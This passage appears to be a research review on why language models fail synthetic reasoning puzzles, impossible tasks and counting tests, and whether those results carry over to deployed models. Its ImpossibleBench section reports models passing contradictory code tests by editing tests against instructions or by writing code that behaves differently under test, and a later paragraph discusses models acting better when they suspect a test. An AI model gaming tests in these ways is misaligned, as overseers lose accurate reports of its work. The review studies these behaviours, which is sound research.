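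- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the single empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

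A program replayed each list of moves and accepted a solution only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the required position.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they were still well below their 64,000-token limit.

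Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason. In one experiment, they put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a method, not just finding one. The evidence is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm in that prompt was a search that tries legal moves and backs out of dead ends, so the models still had to find the solution.

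Performance also differed greatly between puzzles. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

### Long answers and small errors

The first objections concerned the length of the answers. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write down each move. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens. Thirteen disks take 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the 64,000-token limit, so no model could have passed.

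That limit cannot explain the failures with eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models cut long answers short by choice, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks. Stopping early to save space would make a list incomplete, but it would not explain the illegal moves in these lists.

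A score of zero does not show this difference. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same four puzzles and sorted the failures into illegal moves, unreadable output, endless loops and early stops. GPT-2's failures on Blocks World were mostly endless loops of legal moves when the puzzles were of the sizes used in training, and mostly illegal moves when they were larger.

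Long answers also give a model more chances to slip. If it gets each token right with probability p, and must get all T tokens right, then

P(all correct) = p^T

A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right produces a perfect 10,000-token answer in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it does so in fewer than one attempt in 20,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Lawsen attributes the argument to others and rejects it, because a model might detect its limits and adapt.

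The same formula applies to moves. One more disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves 80% of puzzles at one size would solve about 64% with one more disk, 41% with two more, 17% with three more and 3% with four more. Its accuracy would collapse even though it used the same method and had the same small error rate per move.

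Under the formula above, a correct algorithm with rare slips also fails abruptly, so an abrupt collapse is weaker evidence of heuristics than is commonly assumed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles and often found that accuracy fell by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty. The paper proposed that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while an abrupt fall would point to heuristics, but its own discussion of Tower of Hanoi includes the same formula.

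The independence assumption fits the data poorly. If Claude's first error with eight disks comes at around move 50, its error rate is about 2% a move. At that rate, it would make an error in nearly half of its attempts at the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but it solved the puzzle almost every time. Something must raise the error rate per move in longer tasks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. They propose that a model's attention to earlier tokens is slightly inaccurate, that these inaccuracies add up over a long text, and that the output goes wrong only when the total crosses a threshold. Errors at different points are then related. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number of ways in which an error can push the output towards a wrong token. If that number is two, accuracy on a task of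 length c is

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

The table applies both formulas to Tower of Hanoi, where c is the number of moves. The independent error rate of 1% and the r of 0.0001 are only illustrative.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 4% |

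The last column looks more like the published results: accuracy is almost perfect on small puzzles, then falls steeply. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case.

Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models received the plan and the knowledge they needed and only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because they made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning before each answer reduced this effect.

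Shojaee and colleagues reply that chance did not cause the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. It then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with randomness. This rules out unlucky token choices but not the accumulated error that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which comes from the model's computation and would occur without any randomness.

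Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and were probably in the training data, so writing one requires little reasoning. Both points are reasonable. The models evidently knew the method but could not carry it out step by step over hundreds of moves, which is a real limitation but a narrower one than being unable to reason.

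### A river that nobody can cross

The objection to River Crossing is more serious. With a boat for k people, the puzzle has a solution for any number of pairs if k is at least 4. If k is 2 or 3, it has a solution only for

n ≤ 2k − 1

With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross. The original experiment also tested six or more pairs with the same boat. The checking program accepted only a complete and legal crossing, so on these puzzles it would have given zero to every possible reply, including a proof that no crossing exists.

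Lawsen writes that the models lost marks for correctly recognising unsolvable problems, but gives no examples of a model recognising one. The models may have done so, or listed illegal moves instead. Both responses get the same score, so we can't tell from the scores which one the models gave.

In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger ones need a bigger boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they do not say plainly that the original larger puzzles were impossible. They also note, correctly, that most of the models already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. Including impossible puzzles therefore invalidates only part of their evidence.

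In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using only solvable crossings. With ten attempts at each size, the model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, including on the three-pair puzzle that the Apple team's models had failed to solve. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three.

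The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of pairs is a poor guide to the difficulty of this puzzle. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, and no actor is ever without an agent. This takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has very few solutions, and each requires care at every step.

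Tower of Hanoi remained hard even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the puzzle into short stages and asked for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position the model had reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the main cause. However, the split may have added another difficulty, because a solver who resumes halfway has to work out which part of the procedure comes next. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

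Results for later models depend on the puzzle. Utsho and colleagues describe accuracy as collapsing in six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded on block-stacking problems, and Gemini 3.0 Pro outperformed established planning programs. Neither study supports the claim that reasoning stops working at a single level of complexity.

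Later test designers have learned from the dispute. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems automatically, uses a solver to check that each has at least one solution, and leaves out any problem whose shortest solution would exceed a model's output limit. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, the Tower of Hanoi problems stop at eight disks. Even with these safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 56.2% on the hardest group of tasks, so faulty scoring does not explain every failure on such puzzles.

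### Code tests that contradict the specification

When researchers make a task impossible on purpose, they can score how a model responds to the impossibility. In ImpossibleBench, the code tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass them only by violating the specification. Zhong and colleagues built it from the existing benchmarks LiveCodeBench, which contains short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which contains real faults in large software projects.

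The researchers altered the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of a single test, so that, for example, a function that should return 4 has to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a second one that requires a different result for the same input. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on both the original, correct repair and the unrepaired code. If either passed, they discarded the task, which removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

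The models had up to ten attempts and could read and edit the tests, although they were instructed not to change them. On the one-off version of SWE-bench, the pass rates on the impossible tasks were 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. On the one-off version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. All the published rates are for 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

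The conflicting version is a cleaner measure than the one-off version because a model cannot pass it through an honest misunderstanding. A description of a software fault often leaves details open, and a programmer may reasonably look to the tests to settle them, so a one-off change might mislead a model about what the user wants. But no reading of a specification can make the same call return two different values, such as 4 and 5. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

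Some models passed by changing the tests, against instructions. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that behaved differently when tested. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug correctly, noticed that one test made no sense, and confirmed this with a small script. Its instructions were to stop in such a case, but it knowingly edited the test and said so in its final summary.

Other cases are less clear. Opus 4.1 once justified a wrong change as a way to keep older programs working. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 check for cheating, and it accepted this explanation. They could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

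Pass rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the conflicting version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions asked for code that met the specification and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so a pass under them partly reflects how a model resolves contradictory instructions. But the rates were also above 85% when the researchers left out the demand to pass every test, so the contradiction can't fully explain them.

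On SWE-bench, strict wording helped less. It lowered GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting models end a task by asking for human help had a much larger effect on some of them. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. Most of GPT-5's passes therefore depended on a set-up in which it had to keep submitting code. They don't show that it missed the contradiction, since it readily flagged the problem once it could.

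### Multiple-choice questions without a right answer

The format of an exam can have the same effect. MetaMedQA, a medical exam, mixes ordinary questions with some that nobody can answer, and always offers the option "I don't know or cannot answer". In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the answerable questions right, but chose that option for only 8.6% of the unanswerable ones. A model called Jev chose it for 10.5% of them.

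Neither model had been told that some questions might have no answer, and earlier work with GPT-4o suggests that such a warning makes a large difference. GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt, and between 44% and 52% with prompts that included a warning. A warning adds no medical knowledge, so GPT-4o must already have been able to identify many of these questions. People taking an exam also tend to assume that one of the options is right.

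The test includes 100 questions about an organ that does not exist. Jev picked a medical answer for 52 of them, "None of the above" for 38 and "I don't know" for 10. Only "I don't know" counted as correct, but answering "None of the above" to a question about an imaginary organ is weak evidence that the model was fooled.

### Impossibility inside the model

A model's written reasoning sometimes identifies a problem with the task and then continues anyway. In an example from *Circular Reasoning* (2026), the task was to solve Tower of Hanoi with 18 disks so that the number of moves for each disk followed the Fibonacci sequence, which begins 1, 1, 2, 3. This is impossible whichever end the sequence starts from. If it starts with the largest disk, the second largest may move only once, but it has to move at least twice, off the largest disk and later back onto it. If it starts with the smallest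 disk, that disk may move only once, but it has to move far more often. The model wrote that the problem was perhaps impossible as stated, then wrote repeatedly that it might be missing a key insight.

Many models answer without any such remark. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked in the internal states of 11 models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, for signs that they recognize unanswerable questions. They wrote 800 pairs of mathematics questions and 800 pairs of programming questions. Both questions in a pair concern the same operation, but only one has an answer. For example, 84 ÷ 0 is undefined, and the Python expression 'hello' + 5 causes an error. The models often gave ordinary-looking answers to the unanswerable questions, such as 0 for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined.

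Du and Hu recorded each model's internal state just before it began to answer. They first removed the main patterns of variation among the answerable questions, such as topic and wording. From what was left, they computed the average state μ for impossible and for answerable questions, and took the direction from one to the other:

d = (μ_impossible − μ_answerable) / ‖μ_impossible − μ_answerable‖

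They then scored new questions by how closely the models' states pointed along d. A randomly chosen impossible question scored higher than a randomly chosen answerable one 93.9% of the time on average, and at least 84.1% of the time for every combination of model and subject. The states therefore contained information about whether a question was impossible before the first word of the answer.

The models may have answered anyway because they don't process impossible questions the way they process harmful requests, which developers train them to refuse. Earlier research had traced those refusals to another internal direction. If models used the same route for impossible questions, the two directions should be close, but the cosine between them averaged only 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

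This result could be trivial, because harmful requests and impossible sums are such different kinds of text. Du and Hu therefore computed a third direction, between impossible questions that a model had flagged as invalid and those it had answered, and compared it with d. The cosine was 0.40, so the signal of impossibility was partly, but not closely, linked to whether the models flagged a question or answered it. No model gave a plain refusal in a sample of 50 impossible questions for each model and subject.

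A linear probe only shows that information is present, so Du and Hu also changed the models' states while the models generated text. In Mistral-7B, adding d raised the share of answerable questions that the model treated as invalid by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in programming, compared with adding a random direction. Subtracting d raised the share of previously flagged impossible questions that it answered by 38 and 44 points. The direction therefore affects Mistral-7B's behaviour, but other models responded less consistently. In Qwen3-14B, neither adding nor subtracting d worked for mathematics. Strong changes also often turned a model's output into nonsense. Language models labelled most of the responses, and Du reviewed only the uncertain cases.

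Average accuracy conceals large differences between kinds of question. In a breakdown for eight models, the direction identified division by zero almost perfectly. For matrices with no inverse, accuracy was 55% for Mistral-7B, barely better than guessing. For undefined trigonometric functions, the category that includes the cotangent example, it ranged from 67% to 87% across the eight models. Some wrong answers in the last two categories may well occur because the model fails to recognise the problem, even if most other wrong answers do not.

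The direction may also partly reflect wording. "84 ÷ 0" differs from its answerable partner in a single number, and a model could react to the zero without representing that the question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that much of what a probe seems to learn about answerability from SelfAware, a widely used question set, is available from the wording alone, because the unanswerable questions come from different sources than the answerable ones and use different words. Du and Hu reduce this problem by using matched pairs, and they found that the signal carried over fairly well from one kind of question to another.

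All this makes it risky to treat a wrong answer as ignorance. Suppose a model recognises a share R of impossible questions and answers a share a of those anyway. If it also answers every question that it does not recognise as impossible, then the share it answers in total is

(1 − R) + R × a

If a model recognizes 90% of impossible questions (R = 0.9) but still answers 70% of those it recognizes (a = 0.7), it answers 73% of impossible questions overall. Perfect recognition would lower this only to 70%, while halving a would lower it to about 42%. The 73% is therefore a poor measure of ignorance, and teaching the model more mathematics would reduce it very little.

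### Telling the causes apart

A failure can have more than one cause, so the order of the checks matters. Researchers should first confirm that the task has a solution, or that the scoring gives credit for saying it has none, because no other explanation is worth testing before that. The next easiest check is to give the model a clear way to decline. Researchers can also ask the model directly whether the question has an answer, although this works better for some models than others. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, a question like this separated answerable from unanswerable items well in Gemma 2 2B, which scored 0.88 (guessing gives 0.5), but poorly in the Qwen models, which scored between 0.61 and 0.66.

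| What the failure means | Observation that identifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model makes wrong moves on a task with a known solution, well within its output limit, even when it has the method | Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, for the models of 2025 |
| Lack of recognition | Neither a direct question nor the model's internal state separates impossible items from answerable ones | Mistral-7B's near-chance score on matrices without an inverse (internal state only) |
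| Recognition without refusal | The model notes the problem in its reasoning, or carries an internal signal of it that affects its behaviour, and answers anyway | Claude Sonnet 3.7 editing a test that it had shown to be wrong |
| Obedience to the format | The failures largely disappear when the prompt warns that there may be no answer or offers a way to stop | GPT-5's fall from 54% to 9% on conflicting code tests |
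| Scoring error | The scoring program would reject every possible reply, including a correct one | River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three |

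## Do results on synthetic tasks carry over to deployed models?

Even when researchers know why a model failed a synthetic task, the same failure may not occur in ordinary use. Commercial models differ from those in most experiments in size, design, tools and instructions, and researchers who test the effect of one of these differences learn little about the effects of the others.

### Larger models and impossible languages

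Most experiments with impossible languages used the smallest GPT-2, with a little over 100 million parameters. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Yaning Jia and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 10 million words of BabyLM text, altered as in the original GPT-2 study. The table, calculated from the published perplexities, shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on the matching control.

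| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 22% | 17% |
| Every other token first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Second part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32% | 13% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

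Jia and colleagues conclude that scale makes impossible languages learnable. The larger models do have smaller gaps than GPT-2 in every row except the random order, which no model can learn.

But model size doesn't explain the pattern well. Llama 3.2-3B has six times as many parameters as the smallest Qwen model, yet its gaps are larger in every row. Within the Qwen family, the gaps hardly change between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some shrink at 14 billion, by five or six percentage points at most.

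Earlier training is a more likely explanation. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama and Qwen models, which had already been trained on about 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens, respectively. A model already trained on English only has to learn how the new rule rearranges it, while a network with random weights has to learn both the language and the rule. Jia and colleagues do not state whether their GPT-2 started from random weights, as in the original study, or from the published ones. Either way, the models differ in training as well as size. They estimate that even the smallest Qwen model was trained with several thousand times as much computation as GPT-2.

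GPT-2's 32% gap for the displaced marker is also surprising. The rule affects only the verb markers, and Kallini and colleagues found that overall perplexity differed very little between the same languages.

The Qwen perplexities look too low. If a sentence contains n different tokens in random order, no model can predict the order, which sets a minimum for the average perplexity:

perplexity ≥ (n!)^(1/n)

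The nine tokens of "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." have 362,880 possible orders, so the minimum perplexity for random orderings is about 4.1, even for a model that knows in advance which tokens will appear. The Qwen models scored between 3.4 and 3.6 on randomly ordered text. Unless the test sentences were very short, the average probably included something easy to predict, such as the filler tokens that programs add to make sentences equally long, and including it would shrink all the Qwen gaps.

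Jia and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, because disabling parts of each model raised perplexity less in the larger ones. But they measured the absolute rise, and the larger models started with much lower perplexity. A 10% rise is about 2.3 points for GPT-2 but only 0.25 for the largest Qwen model, so the same proportional damage looks much smaller for Qwen.

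The study suggests that a finished model can adapt to many impossible languages after a modest amount of fine-tuning, so a preference seen in small untrained networks need not limit a deployed one. To find out whether larger untrained networks have weaker preferences, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes from random weights on the same text.

### Comparing designs on synthetic tasks

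Developers would also like to know whether synthetic tasks can help them choose between designs, because real training is a poor guide at the scale universities can afford. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Changing only the random seed could move a benchmark score by two to four percentage points, which is at least as large as many differences between designs.

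Allen-Zhu trained small networks from scratch on five synthetic tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. The networks had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

- Depo measures depth of reasoning. The text says which item follows which, and the network names the item several steps after a given one. If d follows a, c follows d and b follows c, then b is three steps after a.
- Brevo measures breadth. The network lists everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly.
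- Capo measures how many facts about invented people a network can store per parameter.
- Mano requires arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 23. For example, (5 × 7) + (3 − 9) is 29, which becomes 6.
- Lano requires long strings that follow an invented grammar with several levels of nesting.

Allen-Zhu compared transformers with GLA, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, three designs that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory so that long texts take less computation to process. All the networks trained on the same data for the same number of steps, so a low score means that a design learned the task slowly, and it might still have learned it with more training.

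The experiments led to a small addition called a Canon layer, which mixes each token's internal state with those of the three tokens before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the state at position t, and the network learns the weights w. On one version of Depo, an ordinary transformer got almost nothing right at four steps, while one with Canon layers got more than half the answers right at eight. When all the designs had Canon layers, transformers followed chains two to four times as long as the other designs did, but the other designs stored about 40% more facts.

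Allen-Zhu then checked these findings in the 1.3-billion-parameter models, which had learned from ordinary web text.

| Finding on synthetic tasks | Result with ordinary text |
|---|---|
| Canon layers rescue transformers that lack position signals | Confirmed |
| Canon layers raise GLA at least to Mamba2's level | Confirmed |
| Mamba2 falls to GLA's level without its built-in mixing of nearby tokens | Confirmed |
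| Compressed memory makes retrieval less reliable | Confirmed |
| Gated DeltaNet fails at Mano and Lano without its built-in mixing | Removing it made hardly any difference |
| Canon layers let standard transformers reason several times as deeply | Not visible |

The confirmed findings are good evidence of transfer because they involve several designs and large effects. The claim about depth remains untested at this scale. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years and three statements such as "X was born in the same year as Y", then asked when X was born. Every model scored between 30% and 36%, which is about chance. Because every model failed this two-step task, the test can't show which design would manage eight steps.

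Allen-Zhu reports that in preliminary experiments with up to 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, transformers with Canon layers clearly outperformed those without. In Part 4.2 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a preliminary version that merges each Canon layer with a neighbouring operation added only about 2% to 3% to the time of each training step. Allen-Zhu expects the synthetic tasks to predict more about real models as training data improves, which is plausible but still a forecast.

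Other attempts to carry results from synthetic data to real tasks have had mixed success. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) studied models trained on synthetic problems about networks of connected points. Accuracy on those problems had a correlation of −0.336 with average performance on real-world tasks, so higher accuracy went with, if anything, slightly worse real-world performance. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that predictions about capacity from controlled synthetic experiments held for small general-purpose models, but those models were trained only on synthetic text, which makes them closer to the original experiments than most commercial models are.

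### How far models can count

Counting identical symbols is a useful case for checking whether test results carry over to ordinary use, because the task is extremely simple and Dai and Fan tested 205 models on it, many of them commercial. The models saw sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and had to reply with a single whole number, without using tools. The researchers started with one symbol and added one at a time.

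They define counting capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact answer more often than not. To estimate it, they fit two accuracy rates to the whole record of right and wrong answers, p₁ up to a length τ and p₂ beyond it, where

p₁ > 1/2 > p₂

The capacity is the value of τ that makes the record most probable, so an isolated error doesn't determine the capacity. For example, if a model gets 99 of the first 100 lengths right and only 5 of the next 50, its capacity is about 100.

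The median counting capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on. Accuracy typically stayed almost perfect and then fell from above 80% to below 20% within a narrow range. Between the 2023 and 2026 models, the median input limit rose about 80-fold, to a million tokens, while median counting capacity rose only from 35 to 56.

Newer models don't always count further than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, Opus 4.7 about 157, and Opus 5 179 without reasoning and 132 with it. If counting measured general ability, these results would mean that Claude had become much weaker.

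Reasoning seldom helped. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, though some models gained or lost a lot, and reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. The answer often depended little on the written reasoning. One model abandoned its written tally at 93 but still gave the correct count of 198, writing "I'll settle on 198 as my count."

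Dai and Fan's explanation is that written notes help only if a model can connect them to a place in the text. A note such as "40 so far" helps little when the 40th "a" looks the same as the 41st. The models did much better on tasks whose steps had distinct labels. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only about 89 identical items, but it followed a chain of about 300 links between named words.

### What the symbols and internal states show

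Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. The difference in prompt length does not explain such drops. A general counting procedure should work equally well for any symbol, so this evidence suggests that the models use a procedure that is at least partly narrow.

Changing the symbols had less effect on how the models ranked. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in log capacity, and differences between combinations accounted for 6%. The rest came from noise and from symbols that suited some models better than others. Among six open models whose capacities were closer, the figures were 39% and 30%, so the choice of symbol matters more when models have similar capacities.

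Dai and Fan also used a linear probe on those six models and could read the count from early layers even when the model answered wrongly. When the true count exceeded a model's capacity, the probe's estimate from early layers still rose with the true count, but more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. Early layers therefore kept some information about the count that did not reach the answer correctly.

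Interventions showed more clearly where the models keep the count. Changing the count at every symbol's position from the middle layers onward moved the answer in three of the six models, while changing it at the last position in the prompt had almost no effect. In another experiment, Dai and Fan replaced the internal states of the last 8 to 12 symbols with states from a different sequence, then let the model continue. If those states carry the running total, the model should continue from the other sequence's count. In gpt-oss-20b it did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases. The same method worked in 9 of 20 cases in gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 in gpt-oss-120b.

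When the method was applied to a task in which objects swap places, gemma-4-26b's answers moved towards the locations in the other story in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% for a control edit. With reasoning switched on, the model reread the story and almost always recovered. The results suggest that counting and tracking objects may share part of a mechanism, but the evidence comes from one model and two synthetic tasks.

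### Counting and long tasks

The strongest sign that counting might matter in ordinary use is that it correlates with the time horizon published by METR, which evaluates AI models. The time horizon estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

Good models tend to do well at many things, so Dai and Fan checked whether the link remained after allowing for general ability. They used a partial correlation. Let c be counting capacity, h the time horizon and g a general index based on many benchmarks. Then

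r(c, h given g) = [r(c, h) − r(c, g) × r(h, g)] / √[(1 − r(c, g)²)(1 − r(h, g)²)]

Suppose counting and time horizon correlate at 0.80. If each correlates at 0.70 with general ability, their partial correlation controlling for general ability is about 0.61. If each correlates at 0.90, the partial correlation is about −0.05, and general ability accounts for the whole correlation.

Dai and Fan found a partial correlation of 0.74 for the METR time horizon across 24 models. They searched 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance result more likely, but the correlation remained significant after correction for the size of the search.

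Counting capacity may add little to a forecast of time horizon, even if the two are correlated. The general index alone explained 81% of the variation in time horizon among models from companies left out of the fit, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. But resampling the models to estimate the uncertainty showed that the change could be anywhere from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 30.

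The object-tracking task also calls for caution. With reasoning off, tracking and counting correlated at 0.66 across 22 models, but at only 0.31 without the five Anthropic models, so much of the correlation may reflect differences between companies' models. Turning reasoning on multiplied tracking capacity by a median of 4.6, but counting capacity by only 1.07.

Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. They also find it unclear why an ability that works without written notes should predict how well agents do, since agents write notes all the time. They suggest that an agent may have to reread its notes and combine them in a single pass, so how much it can handle without writing would limit how many notes it can use.

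### How ordinary use differs from the test

The most obvious difference is that deployed models can often use tools. A model can use code to count the items in a list, provided that the program reads the original data. If the model has to copy the list into the program first, it may make mistakes in copying. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of identical symbols into a tool. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied perfectly up to about 420 symbols and then left out blocks of 50 to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 copied correctly up to about 448 and then added extra symbols. In both cases, code that counted the faulty copy correctly would still return the wrong answer.

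Ordinary lists also differ from rows of identical letters in that a model can use details such as the date and name on an invoice to note its place. But varied lists can be harder when the model must answer immediately. When Dai and Fan mixed the target symbol with others, the six open models got only 10% to 48% of answers right, at counts they handled easily in the uniform sequences.

Instructions and settings can also change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted to at least 320 when it could write up to 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 128 tokens, its measured capacity was between 39 and 65, because it counted aloud despite being told to give only a number, and the limit cut it off. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of neutral instructions before the question made no difference in the one service where Dai and Fan tried it. This suggests that a long system prompt need not affect counting, although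 one that told the model how to work might.

A product's name may not even identify the model behind it. The same service, a reseller, advertised several Claude, GPT and Grok models. All eight Claude names that Dai and Fan tested gave nearly the same answers, including the same mistakes, and the answers under the GPT and Grok names matched those of one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed that only two models were behind all these names. Testing the advertised models would have revealed little about what the reseller's customers were using.

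A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. This probably matters little for counting, because knowing that a question is a test doesn't help a model count further. It matters much more for tasks such as the contradictory code tests, which measure whether a model follows its instructions. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer in the experiment than it is in use.

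### One failure and other abilities

A model that loses count of identical letters may still do well at other long or difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra could count only about 115 letters, but it gave the right final state 97% of the time when Dai and Fan had it follow a made-up four-state machine for up to 320 steps. GPT-5.4 lost count at 174 letters with reasoning switched on, but with high reasoning effort it solved at least 97% of Long and colleagues' analogies in a shuffled alphabet.

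Dai and Fan's account of written notes would explain the difference. A model can label the steps of such a task and go back to any of them, which it can't do with a row of identical letters.

Counting also appears to be a poor guide to other abilities measured by benchmarks. Counting capacity correlated at only 0.24 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and at 0.31 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. The correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was higher at 0.60, but general ability explained it.

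The counting result does support a narrower warning. An agent that has to keep an exact total over many identical events without writing it down may lose count long before it fills its context window, and it may give no sign of the error. Developers can act on this warning without deciding what counting shows about intelligence.

### Evidence that a result carries over

The best evidence of transfer would be finding the same mechanism in the synthetic task and in ordinary work. Researchers would first find an internal state they could edit to change the model's answers in the synthetic task. They would then make the same edit while the model did a real job, without readjusting the method, and check that the output changed as predicted and that a control edit had no such effect. Feucht and colleagues did something close to this when they copied internal states between sums and calendar questions.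 Dai and Fan took a similar approach in moving from counting to object tracking, but nobody has yet tried this test on an agent doing real work.

Outsiders can't look inside most commercial models, so they have to rely on prediction. A synthetic score has practical value if it helps to forecast behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Because general ability already predicts a great deal, the relevant quantity is the improvement over that baseline:

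gain = error using general ability − error using general ability and the synthetic score

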